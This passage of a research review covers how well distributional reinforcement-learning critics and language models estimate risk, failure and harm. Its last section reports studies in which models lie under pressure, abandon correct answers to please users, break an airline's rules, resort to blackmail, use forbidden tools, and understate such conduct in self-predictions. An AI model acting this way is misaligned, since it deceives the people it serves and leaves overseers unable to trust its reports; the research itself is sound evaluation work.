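Using more quantiles reduces the problem but requires more data. To register a disaster with a probability of one in a million, QR-DQN would need more than 500,000 quantiles. In *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026) derived an upper bound on the sampling error that grows roughly as $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of quantiles and $n$ the number of samples for each state and action. Keeping the same bound while going from 51 quantiles to 500,000 would therefore take about 10,000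 times as much data.

Checking the average return may not reveal a bad distribution. On a simple chain of states in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), one training method could collapse the distribution, yet its predicted mean stayed comparable to that of methods that fitted the distribution well.

### Comparing predicted risks with outcomes

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted* (Prasad, 2026) tested critics on MinAtar, a set of small versions of Atari games. The 33 trained agents played Breakout, Seaquest or Asterix. Fifteen used QR-DQN with 51 quantiles, nine used C51 and nine used IQN.

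Prasad looked for predicted risk trade-offs, in which neither of the agent's two top actions is at least as good as the other at every quantile. The size of a trade-off is

$$\Delta = W_1 - \lvert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rvert$$

where $W_1$ is the average distance between the two actions' matching quantiles, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their average returns. If one action is at least as good at every quantile, the two terms are equal and $\Delta$ is zero. If the shortcut fails on 1% of trips, both routes average 90 points. Their quantiles differ by 10 points over 99% of the range and by 990 points over the other 1%, so $\Delta$ is $9.9 + 9.9 = 19.8$.

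For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 game states, ranked them by predicted $\Delta$, and chose 49 from different parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. A program then restarted the game from saved copies of each state, 2,000 times for each of the two actions, and let the agent play on. Prasad counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if it was larger than the outcomes of these runs could plausibly support, at 95% confidence. A real trade-off counted as confirmed if the measured $\Delta$ was larger than chance alone would produce. The following shares of the top 2% were refuted:

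| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

In the rest of the ranking, the refuted share was between 5% and 20%. After correcting for the number of tests, Prasad confirmed no trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. The average correlation between predicted and measured $\Delta$ was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of critic and game.

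Some of the false predictions were for states with no risk left. In 14 of the 70 top-ranked QR-DQN states in Breakout, the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 futures gave the same return. The critics still predicted trade-offs of up to 0.44 points.

The false trade-offs seem to come from the training process. When Prasad trained other agents in the same way on the same game, they typically reproduced only 3.8% of a top-ranked trade-off's size. The critics also didn't improve as the agents played better. In Breakout, the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4 between 500,000 and three million training steps, but the refuted share went from 81% to 83%.

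Selection partly explains the high refutation rate at the top of the ranking, because sorting by predicted size picks out the largest errors and small predictions are hard to refute. To control for this, Prasad shuffled QR-DQN's predictions among the states and repeated the test. At the top of the ranking, 81% of the shuffled predictions were refuted, compared with 79% of the real ones, so the critics did no better than chance at choosing which states to assign their largest trade-offs.

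### A test with known risks

An audit that never confirms a trade-off might be unable to detect one, so Prasad built a ten-step corridor to test this. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus an amount the agent can see, with equal probability. The same audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states, and in the other four the gamble was zero. The correlation between predicted and measured $\Delta$ was 0.92. In a version with much smaller gambles, the audit confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs.

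QR-DQN can therefore learn about risks that are common, immediate and visible. The corridor doesn't test rare disasters, since every gamble has a 50% chance of going badly.

Two earlier versions of the audit gave wrong results. In one, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart from a saved copy played out the same way. The games therefore appeared to have no randomness, and the audit counted all the predicted risk as false. Prasad noticed the mistake only because a game with random events was behaving predictably.

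The other version used 200 runs per action and accepted any measured $\Delta$ above a small fixed threshold. But two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the measured $\Delta$ is above zero even when the two actions are identical. In one Breakout state, this chance difference averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 one time in twenty. The audit counted two-thirds of the predicted trade-offs as confirmed, although all of them were noise.

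### Acting on the predictions

Prasad also checked whether the critics' CVaR estimates helped to choose the safer action. This test used top-ranked states where the measured 10% CVaR clearly differed between the two actions. Such a difference doesn't require a trade-off, because one action may be better in every respect. The table gives the share of these states in which each rule chose the safer action:

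| Critic and game | Highest predicted CVaR | Highest predicted average |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 52% | 48% |
| C51, Breakout | 65% | 71% |
| C51, Seaquest | 28% | 56% |
| C51, Asterix | 36% | 57% |

Each row covers only 14 to 35 states, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, QR-DQN's tail estimates were useful in Breakout and worse than chance in Seaquest. IQN's were also useful in Breakout, but in Asterix they picked the safer action 47% of the time, compared with 73% for the predicted average. Prasad found no way to tell beforehand whether the tail estimates would be useful in a given game.

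### Attempts at repair

Prasad tried three remedies on MinAtar. The first, training QR-DQN to maximize CVaR instead of the average return, didn't help. The audit refuted 88–98% of the top trade-offs and confirmed none.

Averaging the quantiles of five critics lowered the refuted share from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout and none in the other games.

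The last remedy was isotonic recalibration, which corrects each predicted $\Delta$ without reversing the order of any two. Prasad fitted the correction on some states and tested it on the rest. In the corridor, it removed all the false predictions and kept 98–99% of the real ones. On MinAtar, it reduced the refuted share only by shrinking the top predictions to 12–22% of their size, after which the critics no longer predicted any real trade-offs. The corrected predictions were more accurate but still uninformative, like those of the predictor that gave every robot trip a 1% chance of failure.

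Prasad concludes that the critics have no usable information about the true risk. The MinAtar results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the games apparently contain few real trade-offs. If the true $\Delta$ is close to zero in almost every state, it varies too little for even a good critic's predictions to correlate with it much, and shuffling the predictions would change little. The audit shows clearly that critics predict risks that aren't there. It is weaker evidence about whether they would miss real ones, although the poor choices in Seaquest suggest that their predicted tails can be misleading even when the actions do differ.

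The audit also doesn't test estimates of catastrophic failure. The games contain nothing comparable, and a 1-in-10,000 failure has an 82% chance of never appearing in 2,000 runs. Because $\Delta$ compares two actions, it is unaffected by errors that apply equally to both, so a critic that missed the same disaster on both routes would pass. At full scale, Prasad audited one ready-made QR-DQN agent for each of two Atari games. The audit refuted all 14 top trade-offs in Breakout but only two of 14 in Seaquest, and these agents had trained without the randomness that the audit added to the games.

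### Fitting a curve to the worst losses

Some critics use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates very large losses from moderately large ones. They fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the losses beyond a threshold. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, explain why this might help. With $n$ samples, the variance of an ordinary quantile estimate is about

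$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n f^2}$$

where $f$ is the probability density at the quantile. In a thin tail $f$ is tiny, so the estimate is very noisy. A curve with two parameters can draw on all the losses beyond the threshold.

EVAC's critic fits the curve to the worst 4% of its own predicted distribution. In tests, agents risked a penalty whenever they moved too fast, leaned too far or entered a hazard. A simulated running robot with EVAC broke its speed limit on 2.9% of steps, compared with 17–41% for three other methods. But the penalties were far from rare, with a 3–5% chance of occurring at each risky step. And a curve fitted to the critic's own predictions can't recover a disaster that is already missing from them. The main experiments measure the agents' behaviour and CVaR, while an appendix compares the predicted distributions with those from actual runs. *EX-DRL* (2024) uses a similar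 curve in the training targets of a quantile critic for hedging (offsetting financial losses).

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits the curve to costs from the agent's runs. On data from several simulated tasks, the curve matched the extreme costs better than a normal distribution did. These were training data, so the match doesn't show that the curve predicts costs larger than those already seen. The paper's measure of fit, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative probabilities. Errors in the far tail barely affect it, since giving a probability of 1% to an event that happens 0.1% of the time creates a gap of only 0.9 percentage points.

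The estimate also depends on the threshold above which the curve is fitted to losses. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) warns that a low threshold can bias the estimate, because the curve is a good approximation only far into the tail. A high threshold leaves fewer losses to fit.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended that method to neural networks. The method has no critic and estimates the CVaR directly from the losses of simulated runs. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained a network to hedge a stock option while minimizing the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. Only 50 of the 50,000 simulated price paths produce losses in that range, so they also fit the curve to less extreme losses.

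On 100,000 new paths, the network trained with the curve did about as well as one trained on the raw losses. On 3,000 paths chosen for option payoffs in the most extreme 0.1%, its average loss was 10.0 and its largest was 84, compared with 17.5 and 114 for the other network. This is good evidence that the curve improved the training, but it doesn't test whether the estimated CVaR matched the true one.

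### Tail costs in safe reinforcement learning

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured the tail from complete episodes. It tested agents from five standard safe-learning methods on three simulated navigation tasks, with 100 episodes per trained agent and a cost budget of 25 per episode. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. One method, CPO, averaged a cost of 19 on one task, within the budget, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

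They then tried a critic with 32 quantiles and penalized actions with a high predicted CVaR. As the penalty grew, the agents earned almost no reward, yet the worst 10% of episodes still had costs above about 130 on one task and at least 200 on another. The critic could still have been accurate, because it predicted discounted future costs from a single state and action, while the test added up undiscounted costs over whole episodes.

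A related method kept the tail within budget in every training run on three of four tasks in which simulated robots had to move without breaking a speed limit. On two of these tasks, Tetteh and Fleming replaced the predicted CVaR with the predicted average cost, and the agents still stayed within budget, so their success can't be credited to accurate prediction of the tail.

Keswani and colleagues designed their method to rely less on the critic. It chooses actions using an IQN's CVaR, but sets the strength of the safety penalty from the actual costs of recent episodes, so that errors in the critic don't affect the penalty's strength. They also prove that the error in the CVaR of the worst share $\beta$ is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\beta}$, where $\delta$ is the root-mean-square error of the quantiles. This bound is about $3\delta$ for the worst 10% and about $32\delta$ for the worst 0.1%. Their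 main results are the average reward and cost per episode, which don't show how large $\delta$ is.

Testers could apply the earlier tail-calibration checks to these critics. If returns vary continuously, about 98 of 10,000 discounted returns should fall below the lowest of QR-DQN's 51 quantiles. But QR-DQN doesn't predict how far below that quantile they will fall, so testers couldn't check that.

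## Can language models tell how likely they are to fail at a task?

Language models usually underestimate how likely they are to fail at a task. When coding agents failed most of their tasks, their stated chances of failure were often less than half the true rate. Models' ability to rank tasks by risk ranges from no better than guessing to quite good, depending on the kind of task and when they are asked.

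Early results on question answering were more encouraging. According to Lin and colleagues, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when suitably prompted, though training on human feedback could make them overconfident. A year later, Katherine Tian and colleagues showed that models trained on human feedback could still estimate their uncertainty fairly accurately. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that later tests, including those of Miao Xiong and colleagues in 2024, found moderate overconfidence.

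An agent's task takes many steps, and the outcome depends on files, websites and tools as well as on what the model knows. Researchers could estimate the risk of failure from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word it writes, or run the agent several times and compare the results. But Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most companies don't reveal those probabilities, and that repeated runs are slow and expensive. Often, researchers can use only stated confidence, the number a model gives when asked how confident it is.

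### A hundred coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues picked 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that typically require changes to several files. Three models attempted them, and for each model, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The agent gave one estimate before the work, seeing only the task and the existing code, and another after seeing the finished patch. In a third version, it had to search the patch for bugs before giving an estimate. It could never see the test results.

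The table converts their average estimates into chances of failure:

| Model | Tasks failed | Before the work | Finished patch | Finished patch, after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 65% | 30% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 1% | 23% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 36% | 39% | 53% |

Gemini predicted a 77% success rate for its finished patches, but 22% succeeded. The Brier scores in these three conditions ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 that results from always predicting 50%.

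The estimates also distinguished poorly between good and bad patches. For finished patches, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. These figures are imprecise because the sample had only 100 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after seeing the patch, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code lowers the agent's estimate of the risk. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of failure was 55% before the work, because the solution depended on the exact name of an obscure setting. The estimate fell to 18% for the finished patch, which looked sound but failed.

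Asking several models didn't fix the overconfidence. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed beforehand on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. In a smaller test, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, so a bias towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

The agents became more pessimistic when they assessed unfinished work. Claude's average estimate of the probability of failure rose from 42% a quarter of the way through to 83% at three-quarters, above the true rate of 73%. But its confidence fell slightly more on runs that succeeded than on those that failed, and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Only Gemini got better at telling failures from successes during the run, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

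### What a search for bugs changes

Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The ordinary reviewer gave a 15% chance of failure to a one-line patch that did fail. The bug-hunting reviewer gave the same patch a 75% chance after finding that another part of the program would leave out the new information.

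But when most tasks fail, a model can also improve its calibration by raising all its estimates of failure. GPT seems to have done this, since its estimates rose by almost as much on the patches that passed (11 percentage points) as on those that failed (12). Gemini's rose by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, which suggests that these models found some real bugs. Even so, the improvement in their AUROC was small enough to be due to chance.

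Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary estimates, fitting an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. This reduced the ECE to 0.01, far lower than the bug search did. But because the curve always rises, it leaves the tasks in the same order and doesn't make failures easier to tell from successes. With an AUROC of 0.58 and a failure rate of 65%, calibrated forecasts for two randomly chosen tasks would differ by only about 7 percentage points on average, which would be little help to a reviewer deciding which twenty patches to check.

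### Good decisions from bad estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how such estimates affect decisions. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by their likelihood of success. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this ranking, except in the Claude family.

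The models then received nine work contracts, each for one programming task. They could accept or decline each contract, earning a dollar for a success and losing a dollar for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so a model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average.

Overconfidence can cancel the benefit of a model having some ability to rank tasks by their chance of success. Suppose each contract earns a dollar if the model succeeds and loses a dollar if it fails. The model estimates a 90% chance of success for half the contracts and 70% for the other half, but the true rates are 60% and 40%. Accepting only the first half would earn an average of 20 cents per accepted contract. But because both estimates are above 50%, the model accepts every contract and earns nothing on average.

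Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so poor results came mainly from poor estimates. Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose even though its ranking of the tasks hadn't improved. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in both tests so that models couldn't solve a task before giving their forecast.

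In a third test, ten models worked on 499 longer programming tasks and re-estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on the tasks they failed, so their AUROC first improved and then fell below its starting value. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest.

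Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall during a run, while Barkan and colleagues often saw it rise. This may be because Barkan and colleagues got their estimates from the agent doing the work, and Kaddour and colleagues got theirs from another agent reviewing it. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies whether the choice of agent explains the difference.

### When failure is easy to see

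Stated confidence is much more informative on some tasks, at least once the work is finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on hard research questions, most of which required long web searches. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and all measures based on word probabilities were at 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through they were all still below 0.70.

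Li and colleagues attribute this to how often agents change direction. One agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 60% over three unsuccessful searches. It was only 55% confident in the fourth, but that search combined the clues and led it to the correct answer, Francis L. Bartels, which it gave with 95% confidence. On one set of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. An agent's low confidence in a search it is about to abandon is therefore a poor predictor of how the next one will go. In their experiments, letting agents finish and restarting those with low final confidence worked better than interrupting them.

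An agent may also fail without any visible sign. For example, it might order groceries and get a success message at every step, but forget to choose the delivery date. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Comes from Experience* that such failures make some tasks much harder to judge. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was between 0.85 and 0.94 in simulated science experiments, but between 0.58 and 0.83 in tasks that used everyday apps, where failed runs often show no visible errors.

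On programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, discrimination scores were between 0.70 and 0.83, well above the near-chance results of Kaddour and colleagues. The tasks, models and prompts were different, but the higher scores show that poor discrimination isn't inevitable in programming. Calibration varied more widely, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.50 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

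Zhang and colleagues improved the estimates by showing each model its track record. Their program finds 50 similar past attempts on which the model stated similar confidence, and calculates the success rate. It then shows the model these cases, asks for a new estimate and averages that estimate with the success rate. On the app tasks, this raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.86. However, the past attempts need to be graded independently. When the model graded its own attempts, the results were worse than with no grades, because it marked its most confident mistakes as successes.

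The kind of tool matters too. Xuan and colleagues compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools, looking only at questions it got wrong in every condition. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without tools, 90% with a search tool and 95% after training to use the tool. They suggest that confidence rises because a search nearly always returns something, which the model treats as evidence for its answer even when it isn't.

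Running code had the opposite effect. On a set of maths problems, confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 91% with the tool, and to 89% after training. Code can crash or return an error, which is evidence that the answer may be wrong. This measure ignores correct answers, though, so it can't show whether the model became better at telling wrong answers from correct ones or just less confident in general. The pilot also tested only one small model.

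### From steps to a whole run

An engineer might try to calculate an agent's risk from the risk at each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each goes well 99% of the time. Multiplying gives

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

or a 39.5% chance of at least one error. This is correct if the errors are independent but, as in the earlier coin-toss example, can be wrong otherwise. If all the errors happen in the same 1% of runs, the chance is only 1%, and if no run ever contains more than one error, it is 50%. A forecast of 1% for every step would be perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

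The exact formula uses a different probability for each step:

$$\Pr(\text{no error in } T \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the chance of an error at step $t$ if there has been none so far. When errors cluster in certain runs, $\lambda_t$ is lower than the overall error rate, because most of the error-prone runs have already had an error.

Lin and colleagues measured this clustering in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They counted a step as an error if it took the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps implied a 51% chance of at least one error, but the measured rate was 38%.

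Multiplying a model's stated confidence across steps also compounds small errors. Suppose a model is 95% confident at each of four steps but right only 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. The product of its stated confidences is 81%, but its chance of getting all four steps right is 41%. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues with chains of four questions, the expected calibration error was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for the products.

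An error also doesn't always make a run fail. In the ALFWorld runs with an error, the agent got back to where it had been about 60% of the time. Yet only about one in ten of these runs succeeded, mostly because the agent had used up too many of its 50 steps. Qwen's average confidence in its first mistaken action was 86%.

### Checking forecasts during a run

Instead of multiplying per-step estimates, engineers can ask the agent at every step how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose scoring these forecasts with the trajectory-checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE), which is the usual ECE computed by treating every step of every run as a separate case and comparing each forecast with the final outcome of its run.

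Opposite errors at different steps can cancel out in this score. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a gap for each step $t$, which in terms of failure is

$$g(t) = \text{actual failure rate} - \text{average stated chance of failure}$$

for the runs that reach that step. A positive gap means that the model underestimates failure. They tested two models on ALFWorld and two on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. The gaps below are in percentage points:

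| Task | Model | Runs that failed | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 34% | −10 | +29 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | +25 | +61 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 49% | −12 | +42 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | +30 | +83 |

Every model badly underestimated the probability of failure late in the run, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. The single score, TC-ECE, did not show this pattern. Correcting all of the first Qwen model's forecasts with one curve reduced its TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late underestimation almost unchanged.

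A long run is often a sign of failure, because successful agents finish early. On HotpotQA, the first Qwen model succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps, but in only 13% of those that reached the limit of six. The models' forecasts don't seem to reflect this enough. On ALFWorld, a simple forecaster that used only the step number had an AUROC of 0.76 on Qwen's runs, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's own forecasts. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29, so it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. Gemini's forecasts beat the step-number forecaster on HotpotQA, where nearly all its runs were short.

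Run length can also make a model's forecasts look better than they are. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a test of an untrained agent on 64 ALFWorld tasks. The agent's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.78 over all steps, but its first-step forecast was exactly 50% for every task, so those forecasts didn't distinguish between tasks. Comparing forecasts made at the same step removes the effect of run length.

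### Scores for partial solutions

A separate model, such as a *process reward model*, can also make the forecast. It reads a question and a partial solution, and gives a score between 0 and 1. To create the training data, researchers may have a language model complete each partial solution many times. If 12 of 16 attempts reach the right answer, the target score is 0.75. A process reward model trained this way is a value function for text that predicts success instead of failure.

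Scores that rank solutions correctly are enough for a program that only keeps the best of several, but a program that chooses how many attempts to make needs actual probabilities. The calculation is the same one a tester uses to find how many trials it takes to see a rare failure. For a 99% chance of at least one success, the program needs seven independent attempts if each has a 50% chance of succeeding, and 90 if each has a 5% chance.

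*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) used this calculation with a leading process reward model and a limit of 64 attempts at each maths problem. This led to only about one attempt per problem, which implies that the reward model put the probability of success at 99% or higher for nearly every problem. One small Llama model solved 23% of the problems in a standard set this way, compared with 48% with all 64 attempts.

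To correct the scores, Park and colleagues measured how often each language model succeeded from different points in its solutions to 500 other problems. They then retrained the process reward model to give low, middle and high estimates of the probability of success. The low estimate should be below the true probability about 90% of the time, so using it guards against making too few attempts. With this correction, the Llama model solved 46% of the problems using 64% of the attempts.

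The correction helped most on difficult competition problems, where it reduced one Qwen model's ECE from 0.35 to 0.10. Standard methods such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression did less well because they apply one curve to every score. They can't lower a score of 0.9 more for a hard problem than for an easy one, whereas the retrained model can take the problem itself into account.

For the small Llama model, the correction reduced the ECE on the competition problems from 0.236 to 0.004. But the model succeeded on only 0.4% of its attempts at them, so always predicting a zero probability of success would have given about the same ECE.

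The scores can also be wrong because a different model finishes the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Let $r$ be the score, $q_1$ the success probability of the model that produced the training data, and $q_2$ that of the model now in use:

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

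Suppose a strong model would finish a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. A score of 85% is off by 5 points for the strong model and 55 for the weak one. Training on more data from the strong model would remove at most the 5-point error.

Qiao and colleagues found this pattern in problems that combine text and images. When the training and test data came from the same model and similar problems, the scores' errors were centred on zero. When a weaker model finished the solutions, the scores were too high on average, especially for unfamiliar problems. As with safety critics, the estimated probability applies only to the policy that produced the data.

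### Tasks that almost never fail

Most of the agents described above failed between a fifth and four-fifths of their tasks. The coding runs of Kaddour and colleagues lasted up to about 15 minutes each. At that length, the 25 million runs needed to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate would take about 700 years of computing time, although many could run in parallel. Newer models now outperform the ones in these studies, and a more reliable agent produces fewer failures to learn from.

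Existing tests show that a very low stated risk is weak evidence of safety. Before starting a set of tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average failure probability of 1%, but it failed 78% of them.

These results don't show that models would also underestimate one-in-a-million failures. Suppose an agent estimates a 25% chance of failure for every task. On tasks it fails 75% of the time, it underestimates the risk by a factor of three. On tasks it fails once in a million attempts, it overestimates the risk by a factor of 250,000. The way researchers ask for estimates could also lead agents to overestimate rare failures. Many of these studies ask for a number from 0 to 100, and if the agent gives only whole numbers, the lowest risk it can state above zero is 1%.

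Even good discrimination is less useful when failures are rare. Suppose a reviewer reads every run that an agent marks as doubtful, and the agent marks 90% of its failures and 10% of its successes. If half of all runs fail, nine out of ten marked runs are failures. If one run in a million fails, the reviewer has to read about 111,000 marked runs to find each failure. Choosing runs at random would take about nine times as many. This assumes the agent recognizes rare failures as well as common ones, which none of these experiments tested.

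## Can language models judge the chance of harm?

Language models are poor at estimating how often they would do something harmful themselves. They can estimate some risks that don't come from their own behavior well, at least when the probabilities are moderate and they have data on similar cases. But more capable models have done worse than weaker ones at forecasting fast-growing quantities that may suddenly fall, mainly because they set the upper end of the forecast range too high.

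The last section covered models' stated confidence that they will complete a task. A model can also complete a task by harmful means, such as lying to a customer or using a forbidden tool. Developers would like to know how often a model will do this before they release it. Asking the model for an estimate is faster and costs less than testing it in realistic situations.

### Asking a model about its own conduct

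Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations. These tested, among other things, whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, lies under pressure, breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer, or resorts to blackmail. Six of the twelve entries were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

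Each evaluation has several conditions. In the disagreement test, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is the share of correct answers in that subject that the model abandons. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and Blandfort and Pawar calculate the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no such relationship. Like the AUROC, the correlation doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so they also report the average bias and the average size of the errors, given here in percentage points:

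| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Average bias | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on itself, from a description | +0.04 | −19 | 25 |
| Model on AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | −7 | 27 |
| Model on itself, with the exact test items | +0.24 | −9 | 23 |
| Model on AI agents in general, with the exact items | +0.28 | −2 | 24 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact items | +0.35 | −8 | 22 |
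| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | −1 | 18 |

When a model saw only a description of the situation, its self-report gave almost no information about where it would behave worst. Seeing the exact test items helped, but the typical correlation between self-reports and behavior was still less than a third of the maximum that measurement noise would allow.

The self-reports also understated harmful conduct. The worst case was PropensityBench, which puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. The models' predictions there were 42 percentage points too low on average, and every model gave the same flat denial in every condition. Explaining the situation more fully could make the denials stronger. In one evaluation, which offers extra points for an answer that the model believes is wrong, the average rate predicted by a small Gemini model fell from 75% to zero when the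 question explained this incentive.

One reason may be that a model answers "would you do this?" by stating its policy instead of estimating a probability. "I would not" may be a sincere description of a rule, but a forecast of zero implies that the rule never fails. In a follow-up experiment, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the final question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when it was about a typical AI system.

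### Why ask about AI in general?

Suppose a driver correctly predicts that they will speed more often on motorways than outside schools. This doesn't show self-knowledge, because anyone who knows how people drive could make the same prediction. To show self-knowledge, the driver would have to predict their own speeding better than they could from knowing how people generally drive.

The models failed this test because, when shown the exact items, they predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about "capable AI agents in general". Their answers about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as their own (+0.27). A developer who had not asked the generic question might have taken the correlation of +0.24 as evidence that models have some insight into themselves.

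Asking about AI in general removes much of the flattering bias but doesn't make the estimates accurate. The average bias is −2 points because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Even with the exact items, the generic predictions were 19 points too low on PropensityBench and 28 points too high on lying under pressure.

The best overall predictor of a model's behaviour is how other models behaved in the same tests, so this method can't be used for situations that nobody has tested. It also fails when models differ a lot. In the airline test, the correlation between a model's rule-breaking and the average of the others was −0.09. Self-knowledge would be most useful in such cases, but the models' own predictions, made from the opening state of each conversation, had a correlation of only +0.11 with their rule-breaking. Both figures are uncertain because the test had seven conditions.

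The three frontier models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than the smaller models did. On the four evaluations used for this comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for the frontier models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17).

These correlations compare situations for one model at a time. A buyer choosing between models needs to know whether self-reports rank the models correctly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with a questionnaire about habits such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but across five traits their scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, and 0.40 for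 wordiness, the partial exception.

Models also mispredict their own refusals. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some that models are supposed to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. Some of those requests were harmless, so the result doesn't show how often models give harmful answers, but a developer who relied on the predictions would expect too many refusals.

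### Evidence for self-knowledge

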